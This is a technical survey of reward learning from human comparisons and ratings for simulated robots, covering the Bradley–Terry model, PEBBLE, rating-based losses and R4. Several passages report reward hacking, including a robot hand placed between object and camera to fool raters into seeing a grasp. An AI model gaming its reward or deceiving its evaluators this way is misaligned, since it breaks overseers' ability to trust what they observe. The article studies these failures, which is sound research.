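# Learning reward functions from noisy human ratings in continuous control

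## Background: learning a reward from comparisons of simulated movement

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller acts in an environment, receives a number called a reward after each action, and gradually changes its behaviour to increase the total reward. In continuous control, the environment is usually a simulated robot, and the actions are real-valued torques, the twisting forces at the robot's joints. For many movements, nobody can write a reward formula that captures what a good one looks like, but people can often recognise a good one. Researchers therefore show people short recordings of the robot, collect their judgements, and fit a reward function to them. The controller then trains on this fitted function, called a reward model, which is usually a neural network.

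A rater is a person who gives such judgements, and a clip is a short recording. In a comparison, the rater says which of two clips is better, or that they are equal. In a rating, the rater places a single clip in an ordered class such as bad, neutral or good. Raters make mistakes, lose attention and disagree with one another, so a reward model always has to learn from some wrong labels. The standard way of handling these errors was developed for comparisons, which *Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) notes are still the most common kind of feedback for reward models.

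### One task: Hopper

Hopper is a two-dimensional figure with a torso, a thigh, a lower leg and a single foot, joined by three hinges. Its task is to hop to the right. In the most commonly used version, described in the Farama Foundation's *Hopper* documentation, the controller receives a state of 11 numbers at each step: the height and angle of the torso, the angles of the three joints, and six velocities. The state omits the horizontal position by default. The controller then outputs three torques, each between −1 and 1, and the simulator moves forward by 0.008 seconds. Training changes the policy, which is the rule that turns states into torques.

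An episode is one run from a nearly upright start. It lasts at most 1,000 steps, or eight seconds of simulated time, and it ends early if the torso sinks to a height of 0.7 or tilts by 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees. The return of an episode or clip is the sum of its rewards. Many algorithms discount the return by multiplying a reward k steps ahead by a factor such as 0.99 to the power k, so that near rewards weigh more than distant ones.

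At each step, the built-in reward adds 1 point if the Hopper is "healthy", meaning high enough and upright enough, adds its forward speed in metres per second, and subtracts 0.001 times the sum of the squared torques. The torque penalty is tiny, at 0.003 points per step when all three torques are at their limit. A Hopper that stands still for a whole episode scores about 1,000 points. The documentation lists 3,800 as the reward threshold, which amounts to staying up for the full eight seconds at an average of 2.8 metres per second.

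This formula has no term for hopping. It rewards speed and staying up, and ending the episode early penalizes a fall. Hopping is a good way to do all of this on one leg, but removing part of the setup changes the movement. *Adaptive Online Planning for Continual Lifelong Learning* (2019), a paper on agents that learn without a break, reports that a Hopper with no signal from the end of an episode took to rolling along the ground, which can reach the same speeds. The researchers had to write a new reward with a target speed and a target height. The Farama Foundation's version history also records a coding mistake. Until version 5, the code gave the healthy point on every step, whether or not the Hopper was healthy. This hardly matters with early termination switched on, since a fall ends the episode, but with it switched off, a Hopper lying on its side would keep collecting reward.

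Researchers call this reward hacking, where an agent finds an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates cases with a flawed reward, which are fixed by changing the reward, from cases with a loosely constrained environment, which are fixed by changing the environment. It also notes that the boundary is fuzzy, because rewards and constraints jointly specify a task. The rolling Hopper is a borderline case, since its behavior can be blamed equally well on the speed term or the missing termination rule.

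A formula can also work as written and still produce the wrong movement. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) trained Walker, a two-legged robot, on its benchmark's own reward and found that it reached the maximum score while walking on one leg. Other movements have no ready-made formula. In OpenAI's post *Learning from human preferences* (2017), researchers describe spending two hours writing a reward to make the Hopper do backflips. It multiplied the speed of backward rotation by a factor that grew with height, joint effort and backward drift. The robot flipped, but less elegantly than one that had learned from human comparisons.

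### The usual test beds

Four collections of tasks recur in the literature. Gym, continued today as Gymnasium, is an open-source library that gives many environments a common interface (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024, *Gymnasium*). Its robot tasks, including Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Ant, run on the MuJoCo physics simulator. The DeepMind Control Suite offers similar robots on the same simulator, with rewards between 0 and 1 at every step. Meta-World contains manipulation tasks for a robot arm, such as opening a drawer or pressing a button, which researchers usually score by success rate. D4RL contains recorded behaviour, including that of Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, an ant in a maze, and a robot hand handling a door, a pen or a hammer.

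A result on Hopper is hard to interpret without the name of the suite, because the Gym and DeepMind versions are different tasks. *Can we hop in general?* (Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton, 2024) tested the same algorithms on both. The DeepMind version has an extra joint in the torso and no early termination, so a fallen Hopper earns nothing until the episode ends at step 1,000. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used learning algorithm, solved the Gym version but struggled with DeepMind's. Two algorithms that also learn a model of the environment matched or beat SAC on the Gym version but obtained no reward on DeepMind's. Switching off early termination in Gym did not explain most of the gap.

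### The method of 2017

Most later work follows the procedure in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which assumes that the learner sees no reward and can only ask a person which of two clips is better. On the simulated robots, the procedure ran as follows.

1. The current policy moves the robot, and the program cuts the recordings into clips of 1.5 seconds, which is 15 to 60 steps depending on the task.
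2. The program picks pairs to ask about. It draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs, lets three reward models predict the winner of each, and keeps the pairs on which the predictions differ most.
3. A rater watches both clips and chooses the left one, the right one, "tie" or "can't tell". A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, and the program discards a "can't tell".
4. The program fits the reward models to all the comparisons collected so far.
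5. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on the averaged output of the reward models, as though it were an ordinary reward, and the loop starts again.

The steps ran in parallel, with clips, answers and updated networks passing between them. A quarter of the comparisons used clips from an untrained policy at the start, and comparisons became less frequent as training went on.

Most of the raters were contractors who didn't know the environments or the algorithm. For Hopper, they were told to judge clips first by the movement of the robot's centre to the right, and to break near-ties by the centre's height. They were told to consider only what happened in the clip. They took three to five seconds per answer on average.

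Christiano and colleagues changed the tasks in two ways. They removed the penalty on large torques, because a rater cannot see torques in a video. They also replaced early termination of episodes with a penalty that the learner had to discover through feedback, because they found that termination alone reveals part of the task. If an episode stops whenever the robot falls, the learner can work out that falling is bad without anyone expressing a preference.

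With 700 comparisons per task, the method did nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning on the real reward across eight simulated robot tasks. With 1,400 comparisons from a program that always chose the clip with the higher real reward, it did slightly better than training on the real reward, perhaps because the fitted function gave credit for behaviour that usually leads to reward. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient, except on Ant, a four-legged robot, where they were clearly better. This was apparently because the instructions asked for a robot "standing upright", which helped guide the learning.

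Those human results rest on little data, even by the standards of the time. Each human curve shows a single run, compared with five for the program's, and one of the researchers did the labelling for two of the eight tasks. The irregular progress on Hopper came from one contractor who departed from the labelling schedule. The experiment did establish that the method requires a manageable amount of human time, between 30 minutes and five hours per task. OpenAI reports that the backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a researcher's time, while the simulated robot accumulated about 70 hours of experience.

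Christiano and colleagues also tried fitting the reward model to numerical scores, using the true total reward of each clip as the target. On the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better, probably because the size of the rewards varied so widely that predicting them was a hard regression problem. They also found that people were more consistent when comparing clips than when scoring them. Neither finding shows whether comparisons are better than coarse ratings in a few classes, which are much easier to give than scores.

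### From comparisons to a reward: the Bradley–Terry model

Step 4 needs a rule that connects rewards, which nobody observes, to answers, which somebody does. The rule in nearly universal use is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. It takes the probability that a rater prefers clip A to clip B to be a logistic function of the difference in their returns:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (R(A) − R(B))))

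Here R(A) is the return of clip A (the sum of its rewards, normally without discounting), and β is the rationality coefficient. At β = 0 the rater chooses at random, and as β grows the rater more reliably picks the clip with the higher return. In chess ratings, a difference in points similarly corresponds to a probability of winning.

Suppose clip A has a return of 12 and clip B a return of 10. A rater with β = 1 prefers A with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−2)), or 0.88. For a rater with β = 0.5, the exponent is −1 and the probability falls to 0.73. The second rater therefore picks the clip with the lower return 27% of the time, compared with 12% for the first.

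Fitting uses the same formula to infer rewards from the raters' answers. The reward model assigns a reward to every step, the program adds these up over each clip, and the formula gives a predicted probability for the rater's answer. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over all comparisons. This is the cross-entropy loss used in classification. In the example with β = 1, the loss is 0.13 if the rater picks A and 2.13 if the rater picks B. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average loss. In this example, the size of the loss gradient with respect to the difference between the two returns is one minus the predicted probability of the rater's answer. If the rater picked A, the gradient is 0.12 and training widens the difference; if the rater picked B, it is 0.88 and training narrows the difference. The unexpected answer here therefore has about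 seven times as much effect as the expected one, even if the rater chose it by mistake. When the rater reports a tie, training moves the two returns closer together.

Under the plain formula, the predicted chance of a mistake goes to zero as the difference in returns grows, but real people sometimes press the wrong key even when the answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore used a first, very simple error model, which assumes that a rater answers at random 10% of the time.

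Under this formula, comparisons cannot determine the reward's scale or a constant added to every clip's return. Adding 100 to every return gives A 112 and B 110, but the difference is still 2 and the probability still 0.88. Doubling the original returns to 24 and 20 while halving β to 0.5 also leaves the probability at 0.88, because the difference multiplied by β is still 2. The labels therefore determine only the product of β and the reward, not either one alone. The usual practice is to set β to 1 and fit the reward model to this product. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from comparisons, uses the formula in this way without assuming any knowledge of how, or how badly, its raters err, and warns that this may lead to poor inference. If a fitted reward model gives all clips nearly the same return, the clips may be nearly equally good, or the raters may have been careless.

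The missing scale does little harm to the policy, since multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Scale may still affect how smoothly the algorithm learns, so Christiano and colleagues normalized the fitted rewards to a mean of zero and a fixed spread. The missing constant needs more care. When clips have equal length, the comparisons cannot determine a constant added to the reward at every step. If all episodes also have the same length, this constant adds the same amount to every policy's return. But if a fall ends the episode, as in the Gym version of Hopper, the constant can reverse the task. When it makes the reward negative at every step, the best policy is to fall immediately. Christiano and colleagues introduced fixed-length episodes to stop information leaking to the learner, but they also remove this problem.

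*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) formally analyzes such ambiguities for several sources of data. Some are harmless. For instance, if the reward on a step is random, comparisons of expected returns reveal only its mean, but most reinforcement learning also uses only the mean.

### PEBBLE

The 2017 algorithm needed little human time but used simulation inefficiently, because it relied on on-policy learning, which updates the policy from fresh experience and then discards that experience. Christiano and colleagues chose on-policy methods because they tolerate a changing reward, and the reward model keeps changing during training. Off-policy methods such as SAC store past experience in a replay buffer and learn from it many times, but each stored step keeps the reward it had when it was saved, which becomes outdated as the reward model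 changes.

PEBBLE (Lee et al., 2021) solves this in the most direct way, by recomputing the reward of every step in the buffer each time the reward model changes. The stored states and actions remain valid because they record what happened, so only the rewards need replacing. On Quadruped, a four-legged robot and the hardest of the three walking and running tasks, relabelling alone improved performance significantly.

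PEBBLE's second component is unsupervised pre-training, which takes place before any rater is involved. An untrained policy makes the robot twitch, and a person has little basis for choosing between two twitches. For 10,000 steps, the robot therefore receives an artificial reward for novelty, equal to the logarithm of the distance between its current state and the k-th nearest state in the buffer. The reward is higher for states far from those already seen, so the robot tries many postures and movements. The first clips shown to a rater are then different enough to judge.

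PEBBLE trains an ensemble of three reward networks with bounded outputs. Using an ensemble makes the fitted reward more stable. It also provides a way to choose which pairs to ask about, by selecting those on which the networks disagree, but by default PEBBLE selects pairs whose predicted preference probability is closest to one half. Both methods beat random selection on Quadruped but gave no improvement on Walker or Cheetah. Christiano and colleagues had also found that selecting pairs by disagreement sometimes made results worse.

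In the main experiments, a program answered the questions using the task's real reward. Clips were 50 steps long, and the program answered a new batch of questions every 20,000 steps. On Cheetah, Walker and Quadruped, PEBBLE with 1,400 comparisons matched the performance of SAC trained on the real reward, averaged over ten runs. A reimplementation of the 2017 method, with up to 2,100 comparisons, did not match its own counterpart trained on the real reward. The Meta-World tasks needed far more comparisons, with budgets ranging from 2,500 up to 50,000 for the hardest. A person working at the pace of the 2017 contractors, three to five seconds per answer, would need between 42 and 69 hours to make 50,000 comparisons for one run of one task.

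Lee and colleagues also labelled some comparisons by hand, using one-second clips and spending at most an hour on each behaviour. They taught Hopper to backflip with 50 comparisons, compared with 900 four years earlier, and taught Walker to use both legs with 200. These results are video demonstrations, and the raters had designed the algorithm, so the drop from 900 to 50 doesn't show how many comparisons an outside rater would need.

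Much of the later work on noisy labels builds on PEBBLE or its direct descendants. In *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muslimani and Taylor (2024) first trained the reward models of PEBBLE and three successors on random movements, all labelled with the lowest possible reward. This significantly improved learning in 23 of 36 combinations of algorithm and task and made no significant difference in the other 13. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, still use the same loss, kind of pre-training and families of tasks as PEBBLE. A weakness in this common set-up would therefore affect much of the evidence on rater error.

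### When the labels arrive, and who gives them

Both methods collect feedback online, with raters answering in rounds while the policy trains. As the policy improves, it reaches states that earlier clips never showed, and the new questions cover them. When Christiano and colleagues instead asked all the questions at the beginning, performance was poor. The reward model had captured only part of the true reward, and the policy maximized that part in odd, extreme ways. In the video game Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies.

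Feedback can also be collected offline, where raters label stored clips once and the labels then stay fixed. With collections such as D4RL, the policy also learns only from the stored recordings. In the failed 2017 experiment, by contrast, the policy kept exploring under a reward model that no longer received corrections, so that result does not show that offline feedback fails in general. Many researchers can reuse the same offline labels, and Yuan and colleagues, whose platform supports both online and offline feedback, released a crowdsourced set for 30 tasks. However, researchers cannot ask raters about movements that the recordings do not contain.

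A simulated rater is a program that answers in place of a person. It has access to the hidden reward, the simulator's own reward function, which is withheld from the learner. In the simplest version, which Li and colleagues use as their starting point, the program adds up the hidden reward over each of the two clips and picks the one with the larger total. A softer version draws its answer from the Bradley–Terry formula, and researchers can add errors of any kind at any rate. Simulated raters are free and answer at once, and they let researchers compare algorithms over many runs with known amounts of noise. However, they make only the kinds of errors that someone thought to program. Yuan and colleagues object that such experiments assume a perfect expert with unlimited patience, while crowdsourced raters are often unreliable or confused. Muslimani and Taylor tested their method with 16 people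 for a similar reason.

When people rate videos of a robot's movement, the learned reward model can reward behavior that only looks right. OpenAI describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to hold it. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help the raters judge depth.

After training, researchers also use the hidden reward to score the policy, even if every label came from a person. They run the policy and add up the hidden reward it earns. In the DeepMind suite, they can compare its average return with that of SAC trained on the hidden reward itself, which serves as an upper bound. This is sound with a simulated rater, because the same function produces the labels and measures the result. With human raters, the score also depends on how closely their idea of the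 task matches the hidden reward. The contractors who labelled Hopper in 2017 ranked clips by movement to the right and then by height, but the hidden reward is based on speed and staying upright, so a policy could follow their wishes faithfully and still score lower. Conversely, the one-legged Walker earned a perfect score with a gait that nobody wanted. The backflip had no hidden reward, so Christiano and colleagues could only publish videos for people to judge.

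## Fitting a reward function to ratings

A rating is an ordinal, absolute judgement. It is ordinal because the classes have an order but no known distances between them, so the step from "bad" to "neutral" may be much larger than the step from "neutral" to "good". It is absolute because the rater judges each clip against a personal standard, not against another clip. A rater who watches two Hoppers fall over can rate both clips "bad". When comparing them, the same rater can only pick the less clumsy fall or report a tie, and a tie between two bad clips is recorded the same way as a tie between two excellent ones.

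Ratings also put many pairs of clips in order at once. Suppose a rater watches ten clips and calls five bad, three neutral and two good. Each neutral clip ranks above the five bad ones and each good clip ranks above the other eight, so ten labels order 31 of the 45 possible pairs. These orderings depend on the rater's standard staying the same. After a hundred clumsy clips, a rater may start calling a mediocre one good, and such a shift puts many pairs in the wrong order. Comparisons suffer less from this because the rater judges both clips at the same time. *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2024) names limited attention and fatigue as reasons to expect inconsistent ratings.

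Earlier methods used other kinds of human feedback. In TAMER, a framework from 2009, a person gives positive or negative feedback on particular states and actions. The agent usually takes the action with the highest predicted feedback, which, as White and colleagues point out, may not produce the best policy in continuous control. In reward sketching, from 2020, a person gives a continuous signal of the robot's progress towards its goal. With ratings in a few classes, the rater doesn't have to choose a number, but the learner needs a rule that connects a numerical predicted return to a class.

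### A loss for ordered classes

White and colleagues build this rule in four steps.

1. The program adds up the discounted predicted rewards over each rated clip. It then rescales these returns so that the lowest in the data becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. A clip with predicted return R has the normalised return x = (R − Rmin) / (Rmax − Rmin).
2. It divides the range from 0 to 1 into one interval per class. With n classes, the boundaries run from B₀ = 0 to Bₙ = 1, and class i occupies the interval from Bᵢ to Bᵢ₊₁. The program chooses boundaries that leave each interval with as many clips as the rater put in that class.
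3. It computes the probability that the rater chooses class i:

   P(i) = exp(−k(x − Bᵢ)(x − Bᵢ₊₁)) / Σⱼ exp(−k(x − Bⱼ)(x − Bⱼ₊₁))

4. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the class that the rater chose, summed over all rated clips. This is the same cross-entropy loss as for comparisons, with n possible answers.

In the example with ten clips, B₁ lies halfway between the fifth- and sixth-lowest predicted returns, and B₂ halfway between the eighth and ninth. This rule puts the right number of clips in each class, but not necessarily the right clips. An untrained network may place a bad clip in the top interval, and training then lowers its predicted return. Because the boundaries follow the proportions, strict and lenient raters get different boundaries without having to specify them.

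The product in the exponent is negative when x lies inside the interval and positive when x lies outside it, so the class whose interval contains x gets the highest probability. The constant k plays a similar role to the rationality coefficient in the Bradley–Terry model. At k = 0 all classes are equally likely, and a large k corresponds to a rater who almost never errs.

This example uses three classes ("bad", "neutral" and "good") with boundaries at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, k = 10, and a clip with x = 0.5. For "neutral", the product is (1/6) × (−1/6) = −1/36, the exponent is 0.28, and its exponential is 1.32. For "bad", the product is (1/2) × (1/6) = 1/12, the exponent is −0.83, and its exponential is 0.43. "Good" has the same value by symmetry. Dividing each exponential by the total of 2.19 gives a probability of 0.60 for "neutral" and 0.20 for each of the others. The loss is 0.51 if the rater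 chose "neutral" and 1.62 if the rater chose "bad" or "good".

Like comparisons, ratings do not determine the constant added to the reward at every step. For clips of equal length, a reward model that gives 3 points per step in good clips and 2 in bad ones has the same normalised returns as a model that gives −2 and −3, so a clip rated good can still have a negative reward. In the Gym version of Hopper, the second model would again make an immediate fall the best policy. Clips of different lengths narrow the range of possible constants, because a constant changes the return of a longer clip more.

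White and colleagues tested the loss with simulated raters on Walker and Quadruped, using 50-step clips, evenly spaced class boundaries and ten runs per setting. On Walker, with 1,000 labels, more classes gave better results, and five or six classes beat a baseline from the B-Pref benchmark that learned from comparisons. On Quadruped, with 2,000 labels, two or three classes beat the baseline, but more classes made the policy worse. White and colleagues suspect the evenly spaced boundaries caused this. They also ran a user study in which people gave both ratings and comparisons.

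### Where the loss pulls each clip

White and colleagues state that the probability of a class is highest when the return lies at the centre of that class's interval. The numerator in their formula is highest there, but the denominator also changes with x. Neither their paper nor the later work on this loss includes the short derivation below.

Expanding the exponent gives

−k(x − Bᵢ)(x − Bᵢ₊₁) = −kx² + k(Bᵢ + Bᵢ₊₁)x − kBᵢBᵢ₊₁

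The term −kx² is the same for every class, so the factor exp(−kx²) cancels from the numerator and denominator. The remaining exponent is linear in x, with slope k(Bᵢ + Bᵢ₊₁). This slope is largest for the highest class and smallest for the lowest, so raising x makes the highest class more likely all the way up to x = 1, and lowering x makes the lowest class more likely all the way down to x = 0.

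The loss therefore pushes good clips to the top of the range and bad clips to the bottom, rather than to the centres of their intervals. In the example with three equal classes and k = 10, the probability of "bad" is 0.75 at the centre of its interval, x = 1/6, but 0.90 at x = 0. Only the middle class behaves as White and colleagues describe, because by symmetry its probability peaks at the midpoint of its interval, x = 0.5. If the network fits all the labels this way, with bad clips at 0, neutral clips at 0.5 and good clips at 1, the placement rule puts the boundaries at 0.25 and 0.75, and the arrangement is stable.

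This matters for a criticism by Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*. They argue that the loss pushes the returns of all clips in a class towards the midpoint of its interval, although the clips may differ in quality. In their proof, they instead claim that the loss is lowest at either boundary or at the midpoint. Neither version describes the end classes correctly. Their conclusion still holds, because for given boundaries the loss favours a single return for all clips in a class. If neutral clips vary in quality, the reward function that the rater has in mind does not minimise the loss.

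The size of k also matters. With six equal classes and k = 1, the three lower classes are all most probable at x = 0, and the three upper classes at x = 1. Within each group, the classes differ only in how strongly the loss pushes their clips towards that end, so a six-class rating works much like a choice between good and bad.

### The ordered-logit model

Statistics has a classical model for ordinal answers, the ordered logit. It places learned thresholds on the scale of the return, one between each pair of neighbouring classes. With thresholds θ₁ and θ₂ for three classes, the model is

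P(neutral or better) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R − θ₁)))

P(good) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R − θ₂)))

The probability of neutral is the difference between the two probabilities. Each line is the Bradley–Terry formula with β = 1 and a fixed number in place of the second clip's return. A rating therefore amounts to a set of comparisons between the clip and imaginary clips whose returns equal the rater's thresholds.

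To match the earlier example, the thresholds are at 3.33 and 6.67, one-third and two-thirds of the way along a scale from 0 to 10, and the clip is at R = 5. The probability of "neutral or better" is 0.84 and that of "good" is 0.16, which leaves 0.68 for neutral and 0.16 for bad. Training adjusts the thresholds and the reward network together to reduce the negative log probability of the class the rater chose. The thresholds can therefore move to fit a rater who draws a narrow distinction between bad and neutral and a wide one between neutral and good.

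White and colleagues' formula is closely related to the ordered logit. The log ratio of two neighbouring classes' probabilities is k(Bᵢ₊₂ − Bᵢ)(x − Bᵢ₊₁), which is zero at their shared boundary and grows in proportion to the distance from it. The ordered logit learns its thresholds by minimising the loss, while White and colleagues set their boundaries by counting labels. The ordered logit uses one slope throughout, but the slope in White and colleagues' formula depends on the combined width of the two classes, so it separates narrow classes less sharply. In both models, the probability of the middle class peaks at a particular return, while the probability of an end class keeps rising as the return moves further out. The ordered logit determines returns only up to a constant, since adding the same number to all returns and thresholds leaves its probabilities unchanged.

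### Adjustments to the loss in 2025

Rose, White and colleagues (2025) tested different settings for the original method with simulated raters in *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning*, which they describe as work in progress. They recommend a k near 1, which gave the highest average return in four of six combinations of task and number of classes. The evidence is weak. On Quadruped with six classes, k = 1 scored 478 and k = 5 scored 474, each with an uncertainty of about 138. With k = 1 and three equal classes, the formula assigns only a 36% probability to the label "neutral" for a clip at the exact centre of that class, even though the simulated raters made no errors. In practice, k seems to be more a tuning constant than an estimate of how often raters err.

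They also replaced the exponent with −k(x − mᵢ)², where mᵢ is the midpoint of class i. When all classes are equally wide, this is equivalent to the earlier formula because the two exponents differ only by a constant that cancels. When the widths differ, the new formula can predict a class whose interval doesn't contain the clip. For example, if "bad" runs from 0 to 0.8 and "good" from 0.8 to 1, the midpoints are 0.4 and 0.9. A clip at 0.7 is in the "bad" interval but closer to the midpoint of "good", so the formula predicts "good".

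They also varied the simulated rater's strictness by changing the maximum return that they divided into equal classes. On Cheetah, the original formula did best with a maximum of 25 for two classes and 20 for six, while the midpoint version did best with 15 for both. Changing the network's activation function raised the return on Cheetah with two classes from 130 to almost 300. However, the runs that compared values of k had already scored between 372 and 481 on the same two-class task, so the gain may depend on a weak starting point.

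In *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings*, Wu, White and colleagues (2025) added a regression term to the loss. They argue that cross-entropy ignores the order of the classes, so it penalizes mistaking a 3 for a 4 as much as mistaking it for a 1. This is true of a general classifier, but in White and colleagues' formula all class probabilities depend on one return, so the loss does reflect the order. In the three-class example with k = 10, a clip at x = 0 has a loss of 2.3 if the rater called it neutral and 6.8 if the rater called it good.

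Their regression target for a clip is log(1 + α Σ y), where y is the class number, the sum runs over the steps of the clip, and α is 0.5. If the sum covers 50 steps, classes 0, 1 and 2 get targets of 0, 3.26 and 3.93. The step from bad to neutral is then almost five times as large as the step from neutral to good. An ordinal label does not contain this information, so the spacing is an assumption of the method. The full loss weighs the two parts as

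L = Lclass / (2λ₁²) + log λ₁ + Lreg / (2λ₂²) + log λ₂

Lclass is the cross-entropy, Lreg is the squared error of the predicted return, and training adjusts λ₁ and λ₂ along with the network. A smaller λ gives its loss more weight, and the logarithms keep λ₁ and λ₂ from growing without limit. When either loss is held fixed, the best λ² equals that loss, so the smaller loss gets the larger weight.

With 2,000 simulated ratings on six DeepMind tasks, the combined loss beat the original loss throughout. With a suitable number of classes, it also beat PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, trained on the hidden reward. Wu and colleagues ran every setting ten times but reported only means and standard errors, without significance tests. Picking the best number of classes for each task also favours their method over PPO, which has no such parameter.

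*RbRL2.0* (Wu, White and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, also uses the ratings to train the policy directly. The method fits a multivariate Gaussian distribution to the clips in each class except the highest, and another to the current policy's behaviour. It then uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, to push the policy away from poorly rated behaviour. The divergence has a weight of 1 for the lowest class, and the weight roughly halves with each class above it. The printed update rule subtracts the divergence from a quantity that training maximises, which would draw the policy towards bad clips, so the sign is presumably an error.

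The new method scored higher than the original on Walker for every number of classes from three to six, for example 742 against 606 with four classes. The two methods differed little on HalfCheetah. On Quadruped with three classes, the new method scored lower, at 420 against 454, although the text describes a consistent improvement there. The largest reported gain, on Quadruped with five classes, is hard to trust because its entry, 742.05 with an error of 50.99, is identical to the entry for Walker with four classes.

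*Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) keeps the rating framework but takes the labels from AI models that process both images and text.

### R4: learning only the order

Kharyal and colleagues' method, Ranked Return Regression for RL (R4), does not use boundaries. It relies on the fact that one clip from each class already forms a ranking. Training repeats the following steps.

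1. The program draws one clip at random from each class.
2. The reward model predicts the discounted return of each clip.
3. A soft-ranking algorithm turns the returns into approximate ranks, with 0 for the lowest and n − 1 for the highest.
4. The loss is the mean squared difference between these ranks and the class numbers that the rater gave.

Ordinary ranks are unsuitable for gradient-based training because a small change in a return usually leaves every rank unchanged, which makes the gradient zero. Soft ranks change gradually when two returns are close together, and a smoothing constant controls how gradually.

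Suppose the program draws a bad clip, a neutral clip and a good clip, with class numbers 0, 1 and 2, and the model's returns give them ranks 1, 0 and 2. The model ranks the good clip highest but swaps the other two, so the loss is ((1 − 0)² + (0 − 1)² + (2 − 2)²) / 3 = 0.67. A correct order has a loss of 0, and a complete reversal has a loss of (4 + 0 + 4) / 3 = 2.67. The program averages the loss over 64 such draws at each update to make the gradient less noisy.

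Returns can vary within a class because two clips from the same class never appear in the same draw. The number of classes can also change during training. In the experiments with online feedback, the simulated rater first made fine distinctions among poor clips, then merged those classes as better clips appeared. Drawing one clip from every class gives rare classes a large influence. If a rater calls only one clip excellent, that clip appears in every draw.

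### What the theorem guarantees

Kharyal and colleagues prove that a reward function minimises this loss if and only if, for every two clips from different classes, it gives the clip in the higher class the higher return.

The theorem assumes that the rater has a fixed reward function in mind and sorts clips without error by their return under it, so that each class covers a separate range of returns. It also assumes that the reward model can represent that function and that the ranking algorithm returns exact ranks.

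An acceptable function has zero loss on every draw of one clip per class, because its returns rise with the class numbers and the ranks therefore equal the class numbers. Conversely, if the loss is zero for every draw, the ranks always equal the class numbers. Any two clips from different classes appear together in some draw, so the function must order them correctly.

Exact ranks have no useful gradient, so Kharyal and colleagues also prove a version of the result for soft ranks, which approximate them. It holds if every soft rank is within some ε of the exact rank, where ε is smaller than (√(2n) − 2) / (n − 2) and n is the number of classes. This bound is 0.45 for three classes and 0.31 for ten. A reward function is then acceptable exactly when its loss is at most ε². The mistake with the smallest loss is a swap of two neighbouring clips. Their soft ranks are each off by at least 1 − ε,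 so the loss is at least 2(1 − ε)² / n, which the bound on ε keeps above ε².

Whether training meets the bound depends on the smoothing. In the paper's example, items with true ranks of 1, 0 and 2 get soft ranks of 1.5, 0.7 and 2.5. The largest error is 0.7, which is too large for three classes. In a separate check with a smoothing constant of 0.065, the algorithm returned exact ranks for random numbers between 0 and 100. The main experiments used a constant of 1. On a task of balancing two linked poles on a cart, 83% of runs with constants between 0.065 and 1 learned a successful policy.

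The theorem establishes a real advantage over White and colleagues' loss, which can exclude the rater's own reward function. The guarantee is modest, though, because counting the pairs of clips in the wrong order would also satisfy it, since that count is zero for exactly the acceptable functions. The theorem does not determine which acceptable function training will find, and these functions can differ widely. For example, returns of 1, 2 and 3 for a bad, a neutral and a good clip fit as well as 1, 2 and 300. The guarantee covers only the clips in the data, so a policy that moves in new ways may receive rewards that no label supports. The assumption of error-free ratings is the hardest to meet with people, and Kharyal and colleagues analyse noisy labels separately.

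### R4 with simulated raters

In the offline experiments, Kharyal and colleagues compared R4 with White and colleagues' loss on the same simulated, error-free ratings, using four rating classes for two tasks and six for HalfCheetah. They trained five reward models with each loss, then trained a SAC policy on each model. They tested two measures, the return over the last 100 episodes and the area under the learning curve, which is larger when the policy learns faster.

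R4 had the better average on both measures in all three tasks, but only three of the six differences were significant at the 0.05 level.

- On Reacher, a two-jointed arm that moves its tip to a target, R4 had a higher final return (p = 0.040), but the difference in area just missed significance (p = 0.053).
- On the double pendulum, R4 learned faster (p = 0.002), but the final returns did not differ significantly (p = 0.31).
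- On HalfCheetah, R4 also learned faster (p = 0.015). Its final return was about twice as high, at 3,638 against 1,746, but the runs varied so much that this was not significant (p = 0.067).

The main text reports p < 0.03 across all three tasks, which does not fit the result for Reacher.

The online experiments used six tasks from the DeepMind suite and added three methods that learn from comparisons: PEBBLE, SURF (which adds data augmentation) and QPA (which selects clips close to the current policy's behaviour). All methods received the same number of labels from the simulated rater, so those using comparisons had feedback on twice as many clips. Kharyal and colleagues made four statistical comparisons per task, so they set the significance threshold at 0.0125. The table gives their p-values for R4's advantage in the area under the learning curve.

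| Task | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | White and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 0.003 | 0.023 | 0.649 | <0.001 |
| Walker-stand | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Cheetah-run | 0.027 | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| Quadruped-walk | 0.021 | 0.025 | 0.009 | 0.217 |
| Quadruped-run | 0.002 | 0.002 | <0.001 | 0.493 |
| Humanoid-stand | 0.007 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.006 |

R4 had the larger average area in every cell, but it was significantly faster than all four methods only on Humanoid-stand, although the main text claims this for three tasks. On both Quadruped tasks, R4 did not differ significantly from White and colleagues' method on either measure, and on Quadruped-run the older method had a slightly higher final return (467 against 451).

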